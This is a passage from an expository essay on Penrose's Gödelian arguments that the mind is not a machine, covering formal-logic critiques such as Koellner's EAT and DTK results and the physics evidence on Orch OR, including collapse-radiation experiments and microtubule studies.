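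Penrose suspects that his critics are already committed to computationalism, some with "almost religious fervour", and assume his argument has a flaw before they look for one. This is not true of Feferman, who is convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible. He agrees with Penrose that understanding is essential to mathematics and that machines cannot share it, but he says the Gödelian argument does not strengthen his conviction.

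## Penrose's second argument and its tests in formal logic

Penrose's first argument works only if mathematicians could examine the formal system that describes them and see that it is sound. *Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument that doesn't need this assumption, given in section 3.16 and again in section 3.23 as a fantasy dialogue with a robot mathematician. Chalmers found it more novel and interesting than the first and remarked that most commentators seemed to have missed it. This puzzled Penrose, who regarded it as the book's central new argument, though he added that it was not his "real" Gödelian reason for rejecting computational accounts of the mind.

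### The argument in steps

Let "I am F" be shorthand for the claim that the formal system F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" as an extra axiom, and let G(F′) be the Gödel sentence of F′. A mathematician who is shown F could reason like this:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
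3. F′ is sound too, because it adds to F only the statement "I am F", which is true by supposition.
4. G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established a conditional statement: if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
6. If I am F, then F proves everything I can establish, including this conditional. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves G(F′).
7. This contradicts step 4, so I am not F.

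The same reasoning applies to any other formal system. (Early printings of the book had a statement about ω-consistency where G(F′) belongs. Penrose corrected this after Feferman and others pointed it out, and it makes no difference to the argument.)

In Penrose's second argument, F's soundness follows from the supposition in step 1 and the mathematician's trust in his or her own methods. The argument therefore avoids the usual objection to Lucas, which is that F might be as complicated as a brain, so that nobody could tell by studying it whether it was sound. The mathematician also does not have to find out by introspection which system he or she is.

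Chalmers restates the argument with the stronger supposition "I know that I am F". He concludes that people could never know they were a particular formal system, even if experiments seemed to show it. Penrose replies that he needs to suppose only "I am F" and so can draw a stronger conclusion, that people are not identical to any formal system they could come to know, whether or not they would believe it described them.

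Chalmers asks why F could not go through the same steps. If a computer program did so, and F really was the system corresponding to it, the program would wrongly conclude that it was not F. At least one of the steps must therefore be unreliable for the program, and Penrose's argument succeeds only if that step is reliable for people.

### A contradiction without any computers

Chalmers came to think that the unsafe step is the second, in which the mathematician claims to know that their own methods are sound. Daryl McCullough, another of the nine commentators in *Psyche*, suggested the reasoning behind this view to him. It adapts a result of the logician Martin Löb to show that a reasoner who is certain of its own consistency falls into contradiction, even without the assumption that the reasoner is a formal system.

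Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A". The reasoner must know enough arithmetic to follow Gödel's construction, and Chalmers makes four assumptions about what it can assert with complete certainty:

- (1) If the reasoner can assert A, it can also assert B(A).
- (2) It can assert that if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, then it believes C.
- (3) It can assert that if it believes A, then it believes that it believes A.
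- (4) It can assert that it does not believe a contradiction, written "not B(false)".

The first three assumptions are modest. They amount to the reasoner being aware of what it asserts and knowing that it can draw simple inferences. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences then supplies a sentence G for which the reasoner can assert:

- (5) G is true if and only if the reasoner does not believe G.

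The construction uses only arithmetic and the symbol B, so it works whether or not a computer could reproduce the reasoner's beliefs. The rest of the derivation follows. An arrow means "implies", and the reasoner can assert every line.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | B(G) → B(not B(G)) | By (5), G implies "not B(G)". The reasoner believes this implication by (1), so by (2), if it believes G, it also believes "not B(G)". |
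| 7 | B(G) → B(B(G)) | This is (3) applied to G. |
| 8 | B(G) → B(false) | By 6 and 7, believing G means believing both "B(G)" and "not B(G)". By (2), it then believes a contradiction. |
| 9 | B(false) → B(G) | A contradiction implies every statement, including G. |
| 10 | G if and only if not B(false) | By 8 and 9, believing G and believing a contradiction are equivalent, so one can replace the other in (5). |
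| 11 | B(G) | By (4), the reasoner asserts "not B(false)". By 10 it can then assert G, and by (1) it can assert B(G). |
| 12 | B(false) | This follows from 11 and 8. |

Line 12 contradicts assumption (4). In ordinary language, the reasoner sees that believing G would give it contradictory beliefs. It is certain that it has none, so it concludes that it does not believe G. But G is equivalent to the statement that the reasoner does not believe G, so it now believes G.

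The derivation does not use F. This undermines step 7 of Penrose's argument, where the mathematician reaches a contradiction and attributes it to the supposition "I am F". According to Chalmers, Penrose relies implicitly on all four assumptions, which are contradictory even without that supposition. One of them must therefore be rejected whether or not "I am F" is true, and the contradiction is then no longer evidence against "I am F". Chalmers would reject (4). He says people may be sound but cannot know it unassailably. PlanetMath's *Penrose’s second Gödelian argument* quotes a similar conclusion from McCullough, that either the human mind is beyond all mathematics or people cannot be sure that it is consistent.

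Mathematicians lose very little by giving up (4). They can still be as confident in their methods as they are in anything else. They only have to stop counting the consistency of those methods among the results they have established beyond doubt by using them.

### Penrose's answer

Penrose thought that mathematicians would find this unacceptable, because the point of a proof is to produce belief. He argued that if F contains all the valid methods of proof, then surely F is sound. In his view, the contradiction comes from letting the reasoner make assertions about anything, and a reasoner can consistently trust itself if its assertions are limited to a suitable class.

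He chose the class of what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never halts. He imagines a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. No computer could do this, but the example is consistent. The reasoner may privately think that everything it asserts is true. This leads to no contradiction, because the sentence G in the derivation above is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert it. Penrose compares the restriction to one in set theory, where mathematicians can reason about sets and sets of sets but run into contradictions with the set of all sets. He says the book already included his restriction. The robots in section 3.16 may think about anything, but they mark only P-sentences as unassailable.

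The example shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but it is less clear that the second argument survives the restriction. G(F′) is a P-sentence, but the conditional in step 5, "if I am F, then G(F′) is true", is not, because "I am F" is a statement about what people can prove. If F contains only P-sentences, it does not contain this conditional, and step 6 fails. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, concludes that a looser restriction, to the statements of arithmetic, would also block the argument, because it would invalidate steps 3 and 5. Penrose acknowledged that one might worry about how a formal system could use a statement like "I am F", and referred critics to the longer version in his book. He also said he would like to hear a professional logician's view of the restriction.

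### What a mind could know about being a machine

Several logicians have since written out the assumptions of the Gödelian arguments as axioms, to prove what does and does not follow from them. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner does this for Lucas's argument and Penrose's first one. He uses the system EAT, which is Peano arithmetic plus axioms about truth and about what an idealised human mind can prove. According to these axioms, the idealised mind can prove every truth of pure logic and draw the consequences of what it has proved. Whatever it proves is true, and if it can prove something, it can also prove that it can prove it. It can also prove all these axioms.

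Koellner deliberately chooses axioms that credit the mind with knowing more than any person could. Most truths of logic contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles, so no actual person could read one, let alone prove it. If even a mind this powerful cannot be shown to differ from every machine, weaker assumptions will not help Lucas and Penrose.

The idealised mind in EAT trusts itself, much as Chalmers's reasoner does, yet the system is consistent because its grammar is restricted. In EAT, "the mind can prove that" attaches to a statement, just as "it is not the case that" does. It does not express a property of the code numbers that Gödel assigned to sentences, so his method cannot produce a sentence of EAT equivalent to "the mind cannot prove this sentence".

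The logician William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction: either no machine matches the idealised mind's mathematics, or there are truths that the mind can never prove. Determining whether EAT also settles which half is true requires distinguishing three versions of mechanism, which Reinhardt called weak, strong and super strong.

| Version | What it states | Status in EAT |
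|---|---|---|
| Weak | Some Turing machine produces exactly the mathematics that the idealised mind can prove. | Consistent with EAT (Reinhardt) |
| Strong | The idealised mind can prove that some Turing machine does this. | Consistent with EAT (Carlson) |
| Super strong | There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind can prove does this. | EAT refutes it (Reinhardt) |

The last two versions are easy to confuse. Someone can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket it is. Similarly, an idealised mind could know for certain that it was some Turing machine but be unable to know which one. Reinhardt conjectured that this was consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.

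Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have had a correct informal argument against the super strong version and mistaken it for an argument against the weak one, which is the only version a mechanist has to defend. Gödel had seen this possibility in 1951, when he remarked that if the mind were a machine that could not fully understand its own workings, it would misread this inability as inexhaustibility.

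These results show that nobody can prove from the principles in EAT that the mind is not a machine, though they do not show that it is one. Those principles seem to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed. An opponent of mechanism would need a further assumption, such as that an idealised mind could tell of any formal system whether it is consistent. Koellner explains what this would involve by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, so the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. Judging the system's consistency therefore means solving the problem. A mind that could do this for every system would recognise every true P-sentence, which no machine can do, so the assumption already contains the conclusion that the mind is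 not a machine. Stern also finds the assumption implausible, and cites similar remarks by Benacerraf and by Per Lindström, a logician who published papers on Penrose's new argument in 2001 and 2006.

### Truth that applies to itself

EAT cannot express Penrose's second argument. In step 3 the mathematician claims that everything F′ proves is true. F′ contains all that people can prove, and if step 2 is right, this includes the statement "everything that people can prove is true". So the mathematician applies the word "true" to a statement that already contains the word "true", which the grammar of EAT does not allow. Step 5 similarly requires that people can prove something about what people can prove.

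Ideas that apply to themselves in this way tend to produce paradoxes. The best known is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is not true and not true if it is. Gödel thought that solving these paradoxes would make it possible to prove clearly that the mind is not a machine. Logicians now have many theories of self-applying truth, so they can test his idea by checking whether Penrose's argument works in any of them.

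Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, points out that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he uses unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, as he seems to. The usual restrictions on these notions either make his reasoning invalid or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

Stern goes through the argument line by line to see which principles it uses. The simplest reconstruction needs two principles: that whatever people can prove is true, and that people can prove any statement that has a proof from the principles under discussion. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that these two principles contradict each other. The contradiction comes from the sentence "people cannot prove this sentence". If people could prove it, it would be true, and so they could not prove it. It follows that people cannot prove the sentence, which is what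 the sentence says. But this reasoning is a proof of the sentence, so by the second principle people can prove it.

Stating the principles in terms of truth doesn't help. To show that everything F′ proves is true, one must assume that the consequences of true statements are true. The argument also requires "true" to behave normally for arithmetic, and a rule that if a statement holds, one may call it true. Stern shows that these requirements together lead to a contradiction. He then tries applying the principles only to sentences that do not contain the word "true". He regards this restriction as ad hoc, and a contradiction still arises through a sentence about what people can prove. If one drops the assumption about consequences, the remaining principles are consistent but do not imply that the mind differs from every machine.

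Stern found one consistent theory of truth in which a different argument reaches Penrose's conclusion. In this theory, neither the liar sentence nor its negation is true, and an "either–or" statement is true only if one of its halves is, so "either the liar sentence holds or it does not" is not true. But every formal system that uses ordinary logic proves this statement, so no such system can match a mind that proves only truths. The argument is valid, but Stern rejects it because, by the standards of this theory, every system with ordinary logic, including all the usual systems of mathematics, proves something untrue. The conclusion comes from an oddity in how the theory treats the liar sentence and has nothing to do with human insight.

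Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, uses a system called DTK, which adds axioms for what people can prove to a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. The theory separates determinate statements, which are true or false, from indeterminate ones such as the liar sentence. The equivalence between a statement and the claim that it is true holds only for determinate statements. Likewise, the step from a proof of a statement in DTK to the conclusion that people can know it is allowed only if DTK also proves that the statement is determinate. All statements of arithmetic count as determinate.

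DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but neither proves nor refutes either half of it, and Penrose's second argument is invalid in DTK. Koellner shows that these results still hold under stronger principles about what people can prove. He also gives reasons to believe that no plausible change to the theory of truth would alter them. This claim is less secure because nobody can survey all possible theories of truth.

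### A defence of the disputed steps

In *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), the philosophers Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan accept DTK as the right setting but disagree with Koellner about the argument. They describe Koellner as objecting to two steps because each applies a rule to an indeterminate statement. One step introduces truth, which is needed to treat "I am F" as a true addition to F. The other introduces knowledge, which is needed to count the conditional in step 5 among the things people know. Corradini and Galvan reply that both statements can be read as being only about arithmetic. "I am F" then means that F proves exactly the arithmetical statements that people can know. On this reading, the statements are determinate and both steps are legitimate.

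They admit that the repaired argument remains partly inconclusive. It shows only that if some formal system proves all the arithmetic people can know, then people can know at least one true statement outside arithmetic that the system does not prove. This leaves open mechanism in Koellner's sense, which concerns only mathematical results. The extra statement is presumably something like the conditional in step 5, which is partly about what people can know. A machine that equalled people throughout arithmetic but lacked one fact of this kind would be at little disadvantage.

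A later paper, Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explains how their result fits with Koellner's. DTK does prove that no formal system matches people on every statement in DTK's own language. But that claim is indeterminate, so one may not go on to call it true. They therefore prove a determinate version. For any formal system F, at least one of the following holds:

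- People can know some determinate statement outside arithmetic that F does not prove.
- People can know some arithmetical statement that F does not prove.
- F proves some arithmetical statement that people cannot know.

Corradini and Galvan conclude from this that mind and machine differ, but stress that it does not show that the mind is superior. The third possibility is a machine that surpasses people in arithmetic. They add that people could then never know that the machine was consistent, and that it might be inconsistent.

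That addition needs a correction, because their proof assumes that if F is consistent, its arithmetical theorems are true. Feferman's example of a consistent system with a false axiom shows that this does not hold in general. The assumption is correct for P-sentences, and for other statements the proof works if one replaces "consistent" by "sound". The point then becomes almost obvious, because people who knew that everything a machine proves is true could learn any of its theorems by watching it print them.

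### Reasoners who correct their errors

All these systems describe a mind that never proves anything false. McDermott objected to Penrose that real mathematicians make mistakes, and Penrose answered that they can correct them. The mathematician Yasha Savelyev has tried to restate Gödel's disjunction for reasoners who can correct their mistakes.

Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, considers a program that prints arithmetical statements, marking each with a plus if it accepts the statement and a minus if it does not. A statement is stable if the program marks it with a plus at some point and never marks it with a minus after that. The halting predictor described earlier works this way. So does a program that accepts "this equation has no whole-number solutions" for every equation of a certain type and retracts the statement if it finds a solution. Its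 stable statements are exactly the true ones, and no program can list exactly these statements without ever retracting one.

Gödel's original theorems do not cover such a collection of stable statements, because no program can list it, but Savelyev proves that similar theorems hold. If the stable statements include Peano arithmetic and are 1-consistent, then they do not imply their own 1-consistency, and one can use the program's text to construct a true arithmetical statement that does not follow from them. 1-consistency is a weaker version of the ω-consistency in Gödel's original proof, limited to mechanically checkable properties. To guarantee that the stable statements do not refute the constructed statement either, Savelyev needs a somewhat stronger condition, 2-consistency.

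Savelyev applies this to the whole of humanity. He considers the arithmetic that mathematicians would eventually agree on and never withdraw, given unlimited time, and assumes that it includes Peano arithmetic. He also assumes that if the physical processes behind this agreement are computable, some program reproduces it, corrections included. At least one of three things must then be true: some process in the brain that matters to thinking is not computable, the final consensus is not 1-consistent, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that people will never prove. Savelyev finds the second inconceivable because human knowledge appears to converge on the truth. He therefore argues that anyone who thinks the brain is computable should accept the third, an absolute limit on human reason. The argument is only as definite as the idea of an eventual consensus, and he does not try to specify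 fully how to determine that consensus.

If he is right, a computable community of mathematicians that makes errors but corrects them in the long run would still be subject to incompleteness, so there would be truths it never proves. McDermott's answer to Penrose would then be less complete than it looks, though this would not make Penrose's argument work. Savelyev thinks that the argument must contain an error, because it is an entirely mechanical procedure that takes a description of a formal system and returns a sentence.

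His examples also weaken the link between claim 2, that human mathematicians are not machines, and claim 3, that the brain uses physics that silicon cannot reproduce. The equation-checking program runs on an ordinary computer, yet no formal system proves exactly the statements it never withdraws. Suppose someone proved that an idealised mathematician, with unlimited time to correct mistakes, would go beyond every formal system. The same could be true of a computer with unlimited time to correct its own mistakes, so the proof would not show that anything in the brain is uncomputable.

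## Whether the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate

Penrose needs claim 3, that the brain uses physics that silicon cannot reproduce, because a computer that simulated every part of a mathematician's brain would arrive at the same theorems. Established physics does not seem to include any process that a computer cannot simulate, so he has to propose new physics.

### What a computer can simulate

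The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could carry out mechanically. The physical Church–Turing thesis states that a Turing machine can compute what any finite physical system will do from its starting state, to any desired accuracy. Where the laws of physics leave the outcome to chance, the machine can compute the probabilities.

Nobody can prove that a computer could simulate all the physics the brain uses, because that depends on what the laws of nature are. The claim is supported by the fact that the processes known to matter in neurons obey the equations of electromagnetism and quantum mechanics, which a computer can solve approximately, with smaller steps giving smaller errors. The claim is only that such a simulation is possible in principle, however much computing power it needs. Simulating a whole brain atom by atom would need far more than anyone has.

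Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states such as being here and being there. A quantum computer works with superpositions of its memory units, called qubits. Describing 300 qubits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no actual computer could store the description. But a Turing machine has unlimited tape, so it can write all the numbers down and update them after each operation. A quantum computer may therefore be much faster at some tasks, but it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't, and neither can solve the halting problem.

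Discussions of Penrose often blur the difference between quantum computation and physics that no computer can simulate. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, describes Penrose and others as believing that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain successfully. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, who support Penrose's theory, suggest that quantum computation in living tissue might supply the non-computational element of understanding. Quantum computation alone could not do this, because an ordinary program could reproduce, however slowly, the behaviour of a brain that was only a quantum computer.

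Randomness doesn't help Penrose either. No program can predict the result of a single quantum measurement, but a program with a source of random digits can produce results with the same probabilities. Randomness also doesn't let a machine find truths that it would otherwise miss. If a machine that tosses coins is right more than half the time for each question of some type, an ordinary program can find the correct answer by tracing what the machine would do for every possible series of tosses, and stopping when one answer accounts for more than half of them. Penrose therefore needs a physical process whose outcomes are neither calculable nor random.

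### Objective reduction

Textbook quantum mechanics has two rules. A superposition develops smoothly according to an equation until someone makes a measurement, and then it collapses at random into one of its alternatives. The theory does not specify what counts as a measurement. Penrose proposes that collapse is a physical event, which he calls objective reduction, and that gravity causes it. Mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two positions puts spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose argues that the passage of time is not well defined for such a combination, and that it is therefore unstable. It lasts for a typical time

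τ ≈ ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two alternatives. To find E, subtract the mass density in one alternative from the density in the other, and call the result δρ. With G as Newton's gravitational constant, Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write

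E = (G/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r′**) / |**r** − **r′**| d³r d³r′.

More mass in superposition means a larger E and a quicker collapse. An electron, unlike a cat, could stay in superposition practically for ever. The physicist Lajos Diósi arrived at the same collapse time in a different way, so physicists call the proposal the Diósi–Penrose model.

A worked example shows the scale the brain would need. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff associate conscious moments with brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, so that a collapse should take about 25 milliseconds. The required energy is then ħ divided by 0.025 seconds, or about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, goes through their calculation of how much protein this involves. They assume that each atomic nucleus in a protein called tubulin is displaced by roughly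 its own radius, 2.5 millionths of a nanometre. On that assumption it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulin molecules in a single superposition. A neuron contains about 10⁹ of them, so if one in a thousand takes part, the superposition extends over some 20,000 neurons. (McQueen prints the proportion as 0.001 per cent, but his other figures require 0.1 per cent.)

The formula gives the time of a collapse but not its outcome. Anything non-computable would have to be in how the outcome is determined, and Penrose has not proposed an equation for that. Curceanu and colleagues point out that he gives a criterion for when superpositions become unstable but no dynamics, meaning no law for how the collapse unfolds. Mathematicians therefore do not yet have a law they could examine and show to be uncomputable. Diósi did supply a dynamics, but his collapses are random, and a computer can simulate random collapses.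 If experiments fully confirmed Diósi's theory, they would show that gravity makes superpositions collapse, but they would not support claim 3.

### The microtubule proposal

Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, locate the process in microtubules. These are hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide, built from tubulin, that act as scaffolding inside cells and as tracks along which other proteins carry cargo. The authors call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Its mechanism works as follows:

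1. While a neuron is combining the signals it receives, tubulins in its microtubules enter superpositions of different electrical states. (Early versions of the theory used different shapes of the protein.)
2. The superposition spreads along the microtubules and perhaps, through direct connections between cells, into neighbouring neurons.
3. When its gravitational self-energy is large enough, it collapses. This is a moment of conscious awareness.
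4. The states that the collapse selects influence whether the neuron fires, and so affect behaviour.

Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals as evidence that something inside neurons affects firing. In these recordings, the voltage that triggers a neuron varied from one firing to the next much more than the standard model of the neuron predicts. But ordinary chemistry that the model leaves out could also cause this variation, and a threshold that varies can still be computable. Their reason for expecting uncomputable physics in neurons is Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, which most logicians reject. They infer from it that understanding must come from some non-computable effect, and then ask where in the brain this effect might occur.

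### How long superpositions could last in the brain

A superposition is hard to preserve. When surrounding particles collide with an object or respond to its electric field, each of the object's possible positions affects them differently, so they in effect carry away information about where it is. The superposition then spreads into the surroundings, and the object on its own behaves as if it were in one state or the other. Physicists call this decoherence. In a warm, wet brain, it might happen long before gravity had any effect.

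Tegmark estimated how quickly superpositions in the brain would be destroyed. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is roughly 10 nanometres thick. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, all these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. Collisions with water molecules and other ions would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered a kink, a travelling disturbance in the pattern of electric charge along the tube, in a superposition of two places. He ignored collisions and found that the electric field of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take far longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second. Tegmark concluded that the brain processes behind thought are classical, and that there is nothing fundamentally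 wrong with using classical neural networks to simulate them.

Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark about neurons, since their theory does not require a neuron to be both firing and not firing. But they say that his kink is not part of their theory. In Orch OR the two alternatives are separated by about the width of an atomic nucleus. Tegmark used 24 nanometres, the width of the whole tube, which is about seven orders of magnitude more. They also replaced his net electric charge with tubulin's weaker dipole field and accounted for how the surrounding water weakens electric forces. These changes raise the estimate of how long the superposition lasts to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argue that a gel of the protein actin, together with layers of ordered water, could shield bundles of microtubules and extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. The gel would form while the superposition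 lasted and liquefy afterwards to let signals in and out.

They also objected that superpositions decay faster at lower temperatures in Tegmark's formula, whereas cooling usually preserves them in the laboratory. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later recalculation, finds a mistake about temperature in this objection.

Tegmark's figure of 10⁻¹³ seconds should not count as a refutation of Orch OR, because he calculated it for a different arrangement. But the corrected figure is still too short for the theory. Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in the worked example, and only the hypothetical shielding would close the rest of the gap. Both sides' figures are rough estimates, not measurements of a living neuron. *What is quantum biology?*, a 2026 review, still treats it as an open question whether quantum effects matter to living things at scales much above a few nanometres.

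### The search for collapse radiation

Diósi's theory predicts radiation that physicists can look for. The random process that makes superpositions collapse also constantly jostles every particle slightly, and charged particles emit radiation when jostled. The theory spreads each particle's mass over a distance R₀, and the amount of radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, so a small R₀ means much more radiation. Some spreading is unavoidable, because an exact point of mass would have infinite self-energy and would collapse at once. Penrose suggested taking R₀ to be the actual quantum spread of the atomic nuclei in the material, which leaves no number to adjust.

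In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. They monitored a germanium crystal inside copper and lead shielding for about 62 days. Between 1.0 and 3.8 million electronvolts, they counted 576 events, compared with the 506 they expected from known sources of radioactivity, and their analysis found no compelling sign of collapse radiation. From this they calculated that R₀ must be at least 54 picometres (trillionths of a metre). If R₀ were instead equal to the spread of the nuclei in the crystal, about 5 picometres, the crystal would have emitted more than a thousand times as much radiation as the limit allows.

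Two other detectors have since raised the limit. The table uses Diósi's convention for R₀ throughout, as Curceanu and colleagues do.

| Experiment | Material and exposure | Energy range | R₀ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, about 62 days | 1,000–3,800 keV | 54 picometres |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 keV | about 87 picometres |
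| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 keV | 450 picometres |

Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and two others from the Gran Sasso team, wrote their 2026 paper partly to correct the impression that these experiments had ruled out gravity-related collapse in general. The experiments exclude the combination of Diósi's dynamics with Penrose's value for R₀. They leave open Diósi's dynamics with a larger R₀, and versions in which the jostling has no high-frequency component. They did not test Penrose's formula for the collapse time, because the formula predicts no radiation without a dynamics.

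Penrose's answer, as McQueen reports it, is that collapse works retroactively, making it the case that the particle was near one place all along. The particle therefore doesn't suddenly move there, which would accelerate it and produce radiation. McQueen finds the idea interesting but notes that it lacks exact mathematical details. Until Penrose supplies them, the absence of radiation is not evidence for or against his version. For a more direct test, Penrose and three colleagues proposed putting a tiny mirror into a superposition and observing how long the superposition lasts, but experimenters can't yet isolate a mirror well enough from heat and other disturbances.

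The Gran Sasso limit is a bigger problem for the microtubule theory under Diósi's dynamics. With a larger R₀, each displaced nucleus contributes less energy, so more nuclei are needed. According to Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022), members of the Gran Sasso team calculated that a collapse within 25 milliseconds would take about 10²³ tubulins, whereas the whole brain has only about 10²⁰. If whole proteins are displaced rather than just nuclei, 10¹² tubulins would be enough, but the superposition would be far larger than any physicists have achieved in a laboratory. The team called Orch OR "highly implausible" under the simplest collapse model. McQueen accepts the calculation but says nobody had advocated this variant, since Hameroff and Penrose share only the collapse-time formula with Diósi.

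### Anaesthetised rats

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetic gases remove consciousness by acting on microtubules. If he is right, a drug that binds to microtubules might interfere with the gas. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight male rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. The researchers put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and measured how long it took before the rat could not right itself within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. They repeated the test several times before and after giving the drug. Those who took the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

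After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, p = 0.0016). Seven of the eight rats took longer.

The main weakness is that every session with the drug came after every session without it, so the rats might have become used to the gas. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, and their data from the sessions before the drug showed no significant tolerance. But four other rats that never received the drug also took 69 seconds longer in their late sessions than in their early ones, though over a longer period of about 70 days. And when the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which includes their upper estimate for tolerance. A group of rats given only dummy injections on the same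 schedule would have shown how much of the delay was due to tolerance.

Later work strengthens the basic finding. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review from 2026, reports that another group broadly replicated and extended it with different drugs that act on microtubules. In *Conscious active inference II*, the rat study's senior author also cites a recent experiment on mice as confirmation.

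So microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia, but this would not show that they do so through quantum effects. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, and Khan and colleagues grant that disrupting this transport could weaken the signals between neurons, which would fit classical theories of consciousness. They prefer the quantum explanation because Orch OR predicted an effect of microtubule drugs and classical theories made no prediction. That is a reason to take Orch OR somewhat more seriously as a theory of anaesthesia. But measuring how long a rat takes to fall over can't show whether the underlying process is quantum or classical, let alone whether it is computable.

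### Collective light emission

More direct evidence of quantum behaviour in microtubules comes from their response to ultraviolet light. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits part of it. When many tryptophan molecules are close together and regularly arranged, they can share the absorbed energy and emit it jointly, faster and more strongly than they would separately, a quantum effect called superradiance. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that superradiance should occur in microtubule structures with more than 100,000 tryptophan molecules.

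They also measured simpler samples, and *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* separates these measurements from the calculations. At room temperature, free tryptophan re-emitted about 12.4 per cent of the photons it absorbed. Tryptophan in single tubulin units re-emitted 6.8 per cent, and in assembled microtubules 17.6 per cent. Assembly would not be expected to raise the yield this way if each molecule acted independently, so the result suggests cooperation between them. The effect should be strongest in larger networks, which so far have been modelled only in the calculations. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues that experimenters should now try to measure quantum coherence in microtubules directly.

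Anaesthetics appear to affect these energy transfers. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes an experiment in which energy from absorbed light travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules in solution. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate in the solution, and to 5.8 with isoflurane, another anaesthetic. The experimenters attributed the reduction to a change in how the surrounding material screens electric forces.

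Khan and colleagues cite the light measurements as confirmation that quantum coherence survives in microtubules at high temperatures. That seems reasonable for energy transfer after a flash of ultraviolet light. But Orch OR requires a superposition of displaced masses that extends over thousands of neurons and lasts for milliseconds. In the anaesthetic experiment, the energy travelled less than 8 nanometres, the length of one tubulin unit, and tryptophan emits its light within nanoseconds. The experiments also used purified microtubules in solution, and nobody has shown that a living neuron uses the effect.

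### Quantum effects are not uncomputable effects

Suppose future experiments find all that Hameroff and Penrose could hope for: superpositions that span thousands of neurons, last 25 milliseconds, are destroyed by anaesthetics, and influence which neurons fire. This would overturn much of neuroscience and make the brain harder to simulate, perhaps forcing engineers to use quantum computers. But it would not support claim 3, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. Babcock and colleagues, for example, predicted superradiance by calculation.

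The experiments described so far look for superpositions, for the effects of collapse, or for a role of microtubules in anaesthesia. None of them tests whether the outcomes of collapse follow an uncomputable rule. It is hard to see how any experiment could, because experimenters can record only finitely many outcomes, and some program can reproduce any finite list. If the outcomes departed from the probabilities of quantum mechanics, physicists would learn that the theory is incomplete and look for a better rule. They would have reason to call that rule uncomputable only if a theory implied that it was, and Penrose has not yet provided such a theory.

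### Chaos and analogue machines

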